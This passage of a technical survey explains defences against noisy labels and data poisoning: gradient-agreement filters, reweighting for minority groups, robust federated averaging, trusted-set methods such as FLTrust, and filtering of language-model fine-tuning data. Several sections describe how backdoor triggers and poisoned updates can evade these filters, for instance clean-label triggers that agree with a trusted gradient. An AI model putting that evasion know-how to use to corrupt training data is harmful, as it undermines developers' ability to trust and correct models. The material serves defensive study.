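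Applied to single examples, the idea would work well in the toy model, where two correct gradients have a cosine of about 0.01 and two members of the corrupted group have a cosine of 1. It may work less well in trained networks. If correct examples of one class have nearly the same gradient direction, as Nguyen and colleagues suspect, a rule against similarity would discard the most ordinary examples first. Fifty negative reviews of dull films could lose their weight just as fifty copies of a poisoned review would. The defender needs a record of who wrote the reviews to know whether fifty people disliked a film or one person posted fifty reviews.

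## When the correct data is itself unbalanced

Gradient tests can reject correct examples even when nobody has corrupted the data, because the reference gradient mostly reflects the common kinds of example. A rejected example may come from a rare class, like an unusual diagnosis in a set of medical images, or from a rare subgroup of a common class, like pictures of waterbirds on land. It may also be hard to learn without belonging to any particular group, like a dog photographed from an odd angle. A defender can try to correct for rare classes because datasets record the class of each example. Datasets usually don't record subgroups, and difficulty only becomes visible during training.

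### A shortcut that outweighs the true feature

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying rare subgroups, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear against water and most of the landbirds against land, so a model can classify most pictures by the background alone. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report that waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures. After ordinary training, their model classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly, but only 72.6% of the waterbirds on land.

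We can add such a shortcut to the toy model. Each input now has a true feature of strength 1 along μ and a shortcut feature of strength k along ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular and have length 1. The shortcut points to the correct class except in a share q of the examples. All the labels are correct, and we can leave out the random noise because it averages to zero. With the weights at zero, a majority example pushes by μ + kν and a minority example by μ − kν, so the average push is

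(1 − q)(μ + kν) + q(μ − kν) = μ + k(1 − 2q)ν.

The dot product with this average is 1 + k²(1 − 2q) for a majority example and 1 − k²(1 − 2q) for a minority one. With k = 1.5 and q = 0.05, these are about 3.0 and −1.0, so a sign test discards every minority example, even though they are all correct. At this k, minority examples fail the test until they make up 28% of the data. If the shortcut is weaker than the true feature, minority examples pass no matter how rare they are.

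Now suppose that a few labels are wrong, too few to change the average much.

| Picture | Label | Push | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | waterbird (correct) | μ + 1.5ν | 3.0 |
| Waterbird on land | waterbird (correct) | μ − 1.5ν | −1.0 |
| Waterbird on water | landbird (wrong) | −μ − 1.5ν | −3.0 |
| Waterbird on land | landbird (wrong) | −μ + 1.5ν | 1.0 |

A threshold of −2 instead of zero would keep the correctly labelled waterbirds on land and still drop the mislabelled waterbirds on water. But no threshold can keep the correctly labelled waterbirds on land while dropping the mislabelled ones, because a waterbird on land scores higher with the wrong label than with the right one.

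Dropping the minority examples changes the average push from μ + 1.35ν to μ + 1.5ν, which makes the model rely on the shortcut even more. If the next reference gradient comes from the filtered data, a minority example's score falls from −1.0 to −1.25.

The longer-term effect is more serious, because only minority examples reduce the shortcut's weight. In ordinary training, the errors on majority examples shrink while those on minority examples grow. Once a minority example's error is 19 times as large as a majority example's, the two groups' gradients on the shortcut's weight cancel, and from then on the model mainly learns the true feature. A filter that has permanently removed the minority examples prevents this, so the shortcut's weight stays 1.5 times as large as the true feature's and the model gets every minority example wrong.

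AGRA does less damage because it decides again at every step and takes its reference from the unfiltered data. In this model, it readmits the minority examples once their errors are 7.3 times as large as the majority's. By then, the correct class gets a probability of about 90% on majority examples and 30% on minority ones. According to the earlier calculation, if 10% of the labels are wrong, agreement stops revealing wrong labels at roughly the same point.

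### Rare classes and weighted comparison batches

The same formula applies to rare classes. Suppose every input has a feature of strength k that is unrelated to its class, such as the general appearance of a chest X-ray. If one class makes up only a share q of the data, this feature becomes a shortcut to the common class, because giving it more weight makes that class more probable for every input. The gradient of a correct example of the rare class then has a dot product of 1 − k²(1 − 2q) with the average gradient.

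A defender can prevent this by balancing the classes in the reference. AGRA has an option that draws each comparison example with a probability inversely proportional to the number of training examples with the same label, so every class has the same expected share of the batch. Sedova and colleagues tested this option with both losses they used to compute the gradients AGRA compares. The table shows F1 for SMS, Yorùbá and Hausa, and accuracy for the other datasets.

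| Dataset | Cross-entropy, random batch | Cross-entropy, weighted batch | F1 loss, random batch | F1 loss, weighted batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 79.0 | 87.7 | 61.1 | 49.1 |
| Hausa | 41.2 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 46.2 |
| TREC | 61.6 | 62.8 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Yorùbá | 44.3 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| YouTube | 92.0 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

Weighting helped on Hausa, where the most common topic has 53.7% of the examples and the rarest has 7.9%. The gain there was largest with the F1 loss, which also gives every class equal importance when there are more than two classes. On TREC, where the rarest class has only 1% of the examples, weighting improved the score by less than two points.

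The biggest gain and the biggest loss were both on SMS, where the labels are split 64% to 36% between the two classes, so the degree of imbalance alone can't explain the effect. The small declines on YouTube and Yorùbá are within the variation between runs.

The weights depend on the observed labels, which may be wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the rare one has 5% of the examples, and 20% of the labels in each class have been switched to the other. The rare label then appears on 23% of all examples, made up of 4% that belong to the rare class and 19% that belong to the common one. A balanced batch draws half its examples from this mostly mislabelled group, so about 42% of its labels are wrong, compared with 20% in a random batch.

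Weighting still removes the shortcut in this case, and correct examples of both classes pass the test on average. But the signal along the true feature falls from 0.6 to 0.16, so its sign will often be wrong when estimated from a small batch.

Weighting by class also can't balance subgroups that nobody has recorded. If half the pictures show waterbirds and half show landbirds, the classes are already balanced, but a waterbird on land still scores −1.0.

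### Correct examples that are hard to learn

The model learns some correct examples slowly even though their labels aren't rare and they belong to no identifiable subgroup. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, looked for a way to tell these from mistakes. They trained an 18-layer image network on a version of CIFAR-10 with crowdworkers' labels, about 40% of which are wrong. Some correctly labelled dogs had losses as high as those of cats labelled "dog", so a loss threshold could not separate them.

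The direction of learning was more informative. For each image, Pan and colleagues computed the gradient for every possible label, then took the dot product of each with the gradients of the training batches. This resembles AGRA's test of an alternative label, extended to all ten classes. Early in training, the average dot product was highest for the true class, on both correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Later, as the network began to memorise the mistakes, the average for the given label overtook that for the true class on the mislabelled images.

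Comparing labels for one image has an advantage over comparing different images. In the last-layer formula, an image of an unusual dog has little feature similarity to the rest of the batch, so its dot product is small under every label. But the order of the labels can still be informative, because the same feature similarities are used for every label.

Their method, Confidence Tracking, avoids computing these gradients for every image. To first order, a training step changes the model's probability for a class in proportion to that class's dot product, so it is enough to record the probabilities. (The factor of proportionality is the current probability of the class, so the comparison between classes is exact only while these are equal.) The method works as follows:

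1. After each epoch, subtract the probability of every other class from the probability of the image's given label.
2. For each of these gaps, compare every pair of epochs and count how often the later gap is larger and how often it is smaller.
3. Accept the label if every gap has a statistically significant upward trend. After 30 epochs, the later gap must be larger in about 65% of the pairs.
4. Train on the accepted images together with those that an existing method, such as a loss threshold, has selected.

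The biggest improvements came with structured noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, adding Confidence Tracking to a method that selects low-loss examples raised accuracy from 65.3% to 68.8%. With 50% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.2%. Across the noise settings on CIFAR-100, adding Confidence Tracking raised the share of correct labels kept from 69.3% to 82.4%. Adding it to DIST, which sets a separate confidence threshold for each image, gave no significant gain under symmetric noise.

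Pan and colleagues also tested selection on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, where there was nothing to remove. Ordinary training reached 94.5% accuracy, while selecting low-loss examples reached only 92.9%. Adding Confidence Tracking raised accuracy to 93.5%, recovering less than half of the difference.

Confidence Tracking would not help the minority examples in the shortcut calculation. A waterbird on land scores −1.0 with its correct label and +1.0 with the wrong one, so the model's confidence initially rises for the wrong class. The method helps when the rest of the data supports an example only weakly, but not when it contradicts the example. Pan and colleagues warn that selection methods may treat uncommon items as noise.

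### Giving more weight to poorly fitted examples

Research on minority groups often does the opposite and gives more weight to the examples that a model fits badly. The simplest such method is Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues. It trains a model for a limited number of epochs, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model with each of those examples counted several times. The first model tends to learn the shortcut, so its mistakes include many minority examples.

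The table shows results on two image datasets and two text datasets. The worst group is the one on which ordinary training has the lowest accuracy. Group DRO, included for comparison, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, and requires a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the data | Its share of the misclassified examples | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
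|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 0.9% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 0.9% | 7.8% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, while overall accuracy fell by a few points. It hardly mattered which individual examples the method repeated. On Waterbirds, when Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. This suggests the method works by changing the balance between groups.

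In the shortcut calculation, minority examples pass the sign test once each has a weight of 7.3, and a weight of 19 cancels the shortcut completely. A gradient filter would therefore drop the examples that most need extra weight.

This depends on the labels being correct. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random, and the first model classifies by the shortcut alone. It then misclassifies the correctly labelled minority examples (4.5% of the data) and the mislabelled majority examples (9.5%). So about two thirds of the examples that receive extra weight are mislabelled. With a weight of 19, the average push along the true feature becomes negative, and the second model starts to learn that feature backwards. A weight of about 6 would cancel the shortcut and leave the true feature intact, but finding that weight requires knowing the noise rate or being able to measure accuracy on the minority.

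Experiments confirm the problem. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that, on Waterbirds and CelebA, 10% label noise was enough to impair methods that emphasise high-loss examples. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that, with random label noise, Just Train Twice mainly gave extra weight to mislabelled examples, which the model then memorised. The paper's own method gives extra weight only to groups that simple features can describe, and random mistakes don't form such a group. When labels were noisy, this method clearly outperformed Just Train Twice on both datasets.

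Oh and colleagues instead give more weight to examples on which the model is uncertain, whatever their labels. A cow in a desert has features that point to different classes, so the model should be uncertain about it. A cow on grass mislabelled "camel" has a high loss, but the model should be confident that it is a cow. They prove for a simple two-class problem that high-loss examples are more likely than average to be mislabelled, but the most uncertain examples are not. A network can still become uncertain about mislabelled examples if it memorises their labels, so they train the first model with a loss that resists memorisation.

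The hardest case is when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority. In the Waterbirds table above, the mislabelled waterbird on land agrees with the average gradient, and a model that relies on the background would predict its wrong label, landbird, so neither a gradient filter nor Just Train Twice would flag it. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that even a method designed for both noisy labels and shortcuts got much worse with such noise. That method corrects labels using an example's nearest neighbours, which doesn't help if the neighbours are also mislabelled.

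All these methods also need some information about the groups. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training. A validation set of 119 pictures with known groups was enough to avoid this. Jo and colleagues and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) use such a set to weight the training examples directly. This made their methods much less sensitive to wrong labels.

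### Honest participants with different data

In federated learning, each participant's update is an average over many examples, so random mistakes matter less. But participants may hold different data, and a robust average can then ignore some of them even if all are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which just over half of the participants send +1 and the rest send −1. The true average is close to zero, but Krum and the median both return +1.

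They tested this on MNIST with 20 participants and no attackers. Some digits were much more common than others, and the participants held similar data in some runs and different digits in others. Their remedy, bucketing, randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to these averages. The table shows test accuracy, and its last column gives the results for bucketing with groups of two.

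| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Karimireddy and colleagues say that the models with accuracies below 90% learned only the two or three most common digits. If so, the test set must be about as unbalanced as the training data, and accuracy would be far lower on a balanced test set.

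Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each update can move that guess. It did well because every participant still contributes something, but the user has to choose the limit.

In the +1 and −1 case, about half of the random pairs contain one of each and average to zero. A quarter average to +1 and a quarter to −1, so the median of the pairs is zero. However, one malicious update can spoil its whole group's average. If five of 25 participants are malicious, up to five of the 13 groups may be bad, which can raise the corrupt share from 20% to 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* adds that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all, and that an attacker can do the most damage in those steps. The paper's alternative averages each update with its nearest neighbours, and it had consistently smaller errors in the experiments.

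Differences between honest participants also make attackers harder to detect. Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 participants copy the updates of one honest participant, so no filter could identify the malicious updates by their content. When participants held different data, accuracy was 37.3% under Krum and 78.9% under the geometric median, compared with 92.7% under the ordinary average. Bucketing raised accuracy to 53.2% under Krum and 91.2% under the geometric median.

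### A rare truth or a planted pattern

This difficulty has no general solution. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a participant whose update differs greatly from the others may be malicious or may have valuable data that nobody else has. A server that receives only the updates cannot distinguish between these cases.

Suppose the best parameter value is 0 for 90% of the participants and 10 for the other 10%, and each participant's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. If everyone is honest, the best value for the whole group is 1. If the 10% are malicious and only pretending to have such data, the best value is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

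Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error. Let δ be the share of participants that may be malicious and ζ² the variance of the honest participants' gradients. For any algorithm, there are cases in which the expected squared length of the true gradient at its answer is at least a constant times δζ², and more data or longer training can't remove this error.

They also prove an exception for models that can fit every honest participant's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero during training, so a malicious participant who keeps sending large updates stands out. This helps less against poisoned training examples, because a large network can usually fit those too. Their gradients then also shrink, as Hong and colleagues saw with their backdoor.

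The argument also applies to individual examples. Suppose 1% of the images in a skin-lesion dataset show a faint blue ring and have the label "melanoma", although each would otherwise look like an ordinary mole. The ring might be a rare but real sign of the disease, or an attacker might have added it to create a backdoor. If the pixels and labels are the same in both cases, so are the losses, the features, and the gradients in every layer at every step. Any rule that uses only these quantities must either keep the images in both cases or drop them in both.

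Favouring isolated gradients, or distrusting very similar ones, only adds an assumption about what attacks look like. Checking that assumption for the blue rings requires information that isn't in the gradients, such as which clinic supplied the images and whether biopsies confirmed the diagnoses.

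## Comparing examples with a small trusted set

A defender who can't tell from the training data whether a pattern is real can check a few examples by some other means, such as a biopsy, and use the average gradient of this trusted set as the reference for all the others. In the toy model, correct examples have an expected dot product of 1 with the trusted average and wrong ones have −1, even when most of the training labels are wrong.

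In this model, a small number of trusted examples is enough. With ten, the dot product for a correct example has a standard deviation of 0.33, so only about 0.13% of correct examples fail the sign test. When 40% of the labels are wrong, a random comparison batch needs about 512 examples to do as well. However, the defender has to assume that the trusted examples are correct and that they represent the task.

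### Weights from the trusted loss

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, derive a weight for each training example from its effect on the trusted set. Suppose a training step gives example i the weight wᵢ, so that the new parameters are

θ(w) = θ − η Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ.

Let V be the average loss on the trusted set and g_V its gradient at θ. By the chain rule, the derivative of V(θ(w)) with respect to wᵢ is the dot product of V's gradient at the new parameters with −ηgᵢ. At w = 0 the parameters have not moved yet, so

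∂V/∂wᵢ = −η g_V·gᵢ.

Giving the example a little more weight therefore lowers the trusted loss if the two gradients have a positive dot product. Ren and colleagues replace negative dot products with zero, because training to increase an example's loss is usually unstable, and then normalise:

wᵢ = max(0, g_V·gᵢ) / Σⱼ max(0, g_V·gⱼ).

If no dot product is positive, all the weights are zero. The division cancels η and the length of g_V, but an example with a long gradient still gets more weight than one with a short gradient in the same direction.

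To work this out for the four film reviews, suppose the trusted set has one negative review with the same features as A and one positive review with the same features as D, and the model's probabilities are as before.

| Review | Label | Dot product with the trusted gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| B | correct | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | wrong | −1.54 | 0 |
| D | correct | 1.00 | 0.70 |

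C gets no weight. B's label is correct, but it gets very little weight because it shares its second feature with the positive trusted review. D gets the most because the model has not learned about it yet. With equal weights, this batch would weaken the link between the first feature and "negative" and teach the model nothing about the second feature. With the new weights, the batch strengthens that link and teaches the model that the second feature is a sign of a positive review.

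If the trusted set had only the negative review, A and B would each get a weight of 0.5 and D would get zero.

The weights are recalculated at every step, which makes training take about three times as long.

### Results with noisy and unbalanced data

Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one version, the wrong labels were spread over all the classes, and the trusted set had 1,000 images. In the other, all the wrong labels assigned images to a single "background" class, and the trusted set had ten images per class. The table shows test accuracy.

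| Method | CIFAR-10, spread | CIFAR-100, spread | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Trusted images only | 46.6 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on trusted images | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Weights from the trusted set | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

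When the errors in CIFAR-10 were spread across classes, random weights did almost as well as weights from the trusted set, so the gradient comparison explains little of that gain. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights act as a strong regulariser, making it harder for the network to memorise. The trusted gradient matters much more when the errors all favour one class. Even then, the best alternative that also used the trusted images reached 86.0% on CIFAR-10, less than a point below the gradient method, and 55.8% on CIFAR-100.

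The trusted set could be very small. With one-class noise on CIFAR-10, using 15 trusted images lowered accuracy by about two points, and using more than 100 brought no gain. Fine-tuning needed around 1,000 trusted images to reach the same accuracy.

To test unbalanced data, they trained a network to distinguish 4s from 9s in 5,000 MNIST images, with a balanced trusted set of ten. When 9s outnumbered 4s by 200 to 1, the error rate rose by only about two percentage points, while the usual remedies, such as drawing balanced batches, did far worse. At that ratio, about 25 of the images are 4s, and five of those are in the trusted set. The same rule therefore handles both noise and imbalance, whereas a rule based on loss has to favour either low or high losses.

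Ren and colleagues tested noise only up to 50%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, tested every level up to 100%, but they used the trusted set differently. They trained a model on the noisy labels and averaged its predictions over the trusted examples of each class to estimate how often, say, a dog gets the label "cat". They then trained a second model with a loss that takes these error rates into account.

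On CIFAR-10, they gave all the mislabeled images in a class the same wrong label and used 5% of the images as the trusted set. Averaged over eleven noise levels from 0% to 100%, the test error was 6.6% with the correction, 53.3% without it, and 39.6% when they trained on the trusted images alone. The method can still learn from dogs that are all labeled "cat", which a gradient test can only reject. But it assumes that errors depend only on the true class, so it can't represent a rule that mislabels comments containing "subscribe".

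### FLTrust

In federated learning, the server can collect a trusted set of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use one to weight the participants' updates:

1. The server computes its own update g₀ from its trusted examples, usually 100 of them.
2. It gives participant i a trust score of max(0, cᵢ), where cᵢ is the cosine similarity between gᵢ and g₀.
3. It rescales every participant's update to the length of g₀.
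4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious in the attack rows. The first three rows give test error, and the last gives the success rate of a backdoor attack.

| Attack | Ordinary average | Krum | Median of each parameter | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 25% | 18% |
| Designed against the median | 81% | 51% | 75% | 20% |
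| Designed against FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 82% | 20% |
| Backdoor | 100% | 7% | 96% | 2% |

On an evenly distributed version of MNIST, FLTrust's error stayed at 4% when 60% of the participants were malicious, the same as for ordinary averaging without an attack.

Cao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on a version of MNIST where participants held different mixes of digits. The full method had an error of 5%, while training on the server's 100 images alone gave 21%, so the participants' data helped. When negative cosines kept their sign, the error was 28% even without an attack. When the updates kept their original lengths, a backdoor attack with enlarged updates raised the error to 94%. Under the attack designed against FLTrust, the error was also 94% when the server included its own update in the average with a trust score of 1.

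Cao and colleagues studied biased server sets by drawing a chosen share of the trusted examples from a single class. They report that FLTrust works well as long as the server's data don't differ too much from the training data.

A calculation shows how such a bias can do harm. Suppose there are ten classes, the model gives each a probability of 0.1, and half of each participant's examples come from one class. Every image has a feature of strength 1 that is specific to its class and a feature of strength k that all images share. If the server's set contains only 1s, its gradient raises the score of "1" for every image through the shared feature. Once k exceeds about 1.06, the gradient of any participant whose main class is another digit has a negative cosine with the server's gradient, so nine tenths of the honest participants would lose all their influence. If only half of the server's examples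 are 1s, this doesn't happen until k exceeds about 1.9.

### Which examples to check

If checking examples takes a lot of work, it matters which ones the defender checks. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, start from a method related to Ren and colleagues'. It keeps each example's weight from step to step and adjusts it by the dot product of the example's gradient with the trusted set's gradient. If that dot product is always near zero, the weight hardly changes and doesn't indicate whether to trust the example. They therefore look for a trusted set whose gradient has a large dot product, positive or negative, with the gradients of as many training examples as possible.

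Searching every possible set would take too long, so they approximate the problem by clustering. They train a model on the noisy data, cluster the training examples by their gradients at several points in that run, and check the example nearest each cluster's centre. Since the labels are still unreliable at this stage, they leave out the part of the gradient that depends on the label, using p instead of p − y in the last-layer formula.

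The table shows test accuracy. In the "fixed" rows, 60% of the labels are wrong, and mislabeled examples from the same class all have the same wrong label. In the "spread" row, 60% of the labels were changed at random.

| Data | Labels checked | Ordinary training | Random choice | Last-layer clusters | Clusters from several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fixed | 20 | 51.7 | 85.7 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
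| CIFAR-10, fixed | 50 | 40.2 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-100, fixed | 200 | 27.2 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-100, spread | 200 | 43.6 | 42.3 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-100, crowdworkers' errors | 200 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The fixed rows are good evidence that a trusted set removes the need for a correct majority. In these rows, most labels in each class are wrong and agree with one another. Wu and colleagues still raised accuracy from 52% to 86% with 20 checked digits, even when they picked the digits at random.

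Choosing images at random didn't help on CIFAR-100 with spread-out noise, possibly because 200 random images leave out about 13 of the 100 classes. Choosing by clusters scored at least seven points higher than random choice. Preparing the gradients took three minutes for the last-layer version and two and a half hours for the other version, which scored at most 2.5 points higher. Wu and colleagues simulated the checking by looking up the true labels, so these results don't account for mistakes by human checkers.

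### Class prototypes and the 2ε condition

Averaging over the whole trusted set mixes the classes together, which made it harder to find wrong labels in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, use a separate reference gradient for each class. Their model learns a series of tasks, each with new classes, and 5% of the images in each task carry a backdoor. For each task, the method does the following:

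1. Split each class into two clusters by the images' features, and set aside the tighter one as suspicious, because a shared trigger should make images more alike.
2. Train on the rest and average their features to get a prototype for each class.
3. Give each suspicious image the label that the model finds most probable.
4. Compute the gradient for that class's row of last-layer weights, once for the image and once for the prototype. If the cosine distance between the two is below a threshold, train on the image with its new label.

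Nobody checks any examples, so these prototypes are only as reliable as the clustering.

Lin and colleagues prove that step 4 can work under a separation condition. Let g* be the reference gradient for a class. If every correctly labelled example has a gradient within ε of g*, and every poisoned one has a gradient more than 2ε away, then some threshold separates them. This is obvious for Euclidean distance, even without the factor of 2, which comes from converting to cosine distance. If poisoned gradients are at least γ from g*, the proof bounds the cosine distance above by 2ε²/|g*|² for correct examples and below by γ²/(2|g*|²) for poisoned ones. The second bound is larger when γ > 2ε.

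The bound for poisoned examples is false in general, because a gradient can be far from g* and still point the same way. For example, if g* = (3, 4), ε = 1 and the poisoned gradient is (6, 8), the distance between the two gradients is 5. This is more than 2ε, so according to the proof the cosine distance is at least 0.5. The cosine distance is actually zero, so no threshold on it can reject this example. The bound would need a condition on angles instead of distances.

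Step 4 also uses less gradient information than it seems to. By the last-layer formula, the gradient for the labelled class's row is the feature vector times p − 1, where p is that class's probability. Cosine similarity discards the factor p − 1, so the comparison reduces to the cosine between the image's features and the prototype's. Lin and colleagues mention this cancellation when discussing their implementation.

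They assume the 2ε condition and don't measure ε or γ. They do measure the cosine distance, on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned images. It was typically below 0.2 for clean images and above the threshold of 0.4 for a substantial portion of the poisoned images with a wrong new label. The two groups therefore differ on average, but this threshold does not separate them completely. In a separate test with 5% poisoned images, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the backdoor's success rate from about zero to 2.7%.

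The whole method did very well, with a backdoor success rate of 0.07% and an accuracy of 90.9% on CIFAR-100, but it is unclear how much the relabelling in step 4 contributes. In one ablation, leaving it out changed accuracy from 91.2% to 91.4% and the backdoor success rate from 0.08% to 0.14%. In another, adding it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%.

### Noise in a small trusted set

AGRA draws new comparison examples at every step, so their random peculiarities average out over time. A trusted set is usually too small for that, and a well-informed attacker can exploit its peculiarities. An update can get a positive trust score by matching the noise in the server's gradient, even if it opposes the signal.

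Suppose that in the toy model, each honest participant's update averages 100 examples and the malicious participants know the server's gradient. We can then calculate what share of participants must be malicious for FLTrust to move the parameters away from μ.

| Trusted examples | Malicious share needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

The middle row is consistent with FLTrust's success against 60% malicious participants. Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from any number of malicious participants, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The limit is proportional to √(d/m) for d parameters and m trusted examples, so it's very loose for a model with 100,000 parameters and 100 trusted examples.

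### Missing groups and contaminated sets

Comparing examples with a trusted set can reject correct minority examples even when everything in the set is correct. In the shortcut calculation from the previous section, minority examples such as waterbirds on land make up 5% of the data. A random trusted set of ten therefore has a 60% chance of containing none of them, in which case the comparison would reject them. Including them at 5% barely helps, because the trusted average then favours the shortcut as much as the training average does. If they make up half of the trusted set, the shortcut cancels out and every correct example scores 1. The trusted set therefore has to reflect how much each group should count, and the defender has to know which groups exist.

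When the trusted labels contain random mistakes, the earlier majority condition applies again, now to the trusted set. With two wrong labels among ten, about 3% of correct examples fail the sign test, and with four wrong, about a quarter fail.

Coordinated contamination is much worse. Suppose one of ten trusted examples belongs to the group from the earlier calculation whose gradients all point along v. Other members of that group in the training data then score 10, while correct examples score 0.9. Rechecking can't reveal poisons with correct-looking labels, so the source of the trusted examples matters too. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which has employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create trusted data. But a separate source doesn't protect against shared misunderstandings. If the checkers also think that "subscribe" means spam, the trusted gradient will favour the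 faulty rule.

### Poisons that agree with the trusted gradient

A backdoor example can pass the test even when the trusted set is perfect. Suppose a trigger adds κv to an example's push, with v at right angles to μ. If the example's label is wrong, its push is −μ + κv, which scores −1, so it gets no weight. If the label looks correct, the push is μ + κv, which scores 1, the same as an ordinary example. Because the trusted inputs contain no trigger, their gradient has no expected component along v. A larger κ therefore strengthens the backdoor without changing the expected score.

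FLTrust's backdoor tests used triggered images with changed labels, which conflict with the trusted data at least at first. The tests provide little evidence about triggers on correctly labelled images. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse against triggers that keep an image close to its class.

The blue rings in the skin-lesion dataset are an example of this if the melanoma labels look plausible. Checked images with rings would help, but the defender may not have any. If the ring is a real sign of melanoma that appears in 1% of images, a separately collected trusted set of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing none. The absence of rings from the trusted set is therefore only weak evidence that an attacker added them to the training data.

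## Filtering fine-tuning data for language models

Comparing gradients is harder for language models because their training examples are long texts and their gradients are very large. It is also more necessary, because fine-tuning data usually consists of prompts paired with good responses, often from many sources that nobody has checked by hand.

### One gradient for a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A response of T tokens is therefore a series of T classifications, with the whole vocabulary as the classes. Training usually averages the loss over these tokens, so by the last-layer formula the gradient for the output layer is

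G = (1/T) · Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ) hₜᵀ,

where pₜ, yₜ and hₜ are the probabilities, the correct token and the features at position t. The dot product of two such gradients averages the error agreement times the feature similarity over every pair of tokens from the two responses. One wrong figure in an otherwise correct answer of 200 tokens has a weight of only 1/200 in its gradient, so a comparison of whole examples can easily miss it.

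Averaging also makes the gradients of long responses smaller. If the token gradients all had the same norm and pointed in unrelated directions, averaging T of them would reduce the norm by a factor of √T, so a 4-token answer would have a gradient ten times as large as a 400-token one. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this tendency in real data. The dot product strongly favoured short responses, which made the resulting models markedly worse, so they used cosine similarity instead.

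Response length also affects scores that don't compare examples with one another. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes Self-Inf-N, a method for finding harmful fine-tuning examples. It takes the dot product of each example's gradient with itself, on the theory that outliers have large gradients. The final score also includes the response's length, to reduce the effect of length on the results.

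### How LESS compresses and compares gradients

Xia and colleagues had about 270,000 fine-tuning examples. Storing a full gradient of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2 for each example would take about 3,800 terabytes, at two bytes per number. They reduced the storage needed in two ways.

The first is LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a low-rank adapter for each weight matrix. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 4 has 32,768. In LESS, the adapter gradients have less than 2% as many entries as the model has weights.

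The second step is random projection, which multiplies each adapter gradient by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s to reduce it to 8,192 numbers. This approximately preserves dot products. The error in a cosine is about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, which is small for most purposes but as large as the cosine between two correct examples in the toy model. Projected gradients are therefore better for comparing an example with an average than for comparing two single examples. With both steps, the gradients at four checkpoints take 17.7 gigabytes.

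LESS works as follows:

1. Train adapters on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each.
2. At every checkpoint, compute a projected vector for each training example. This is the step that the example would cause under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which rescales each entry of the gradient by its typical recent size.
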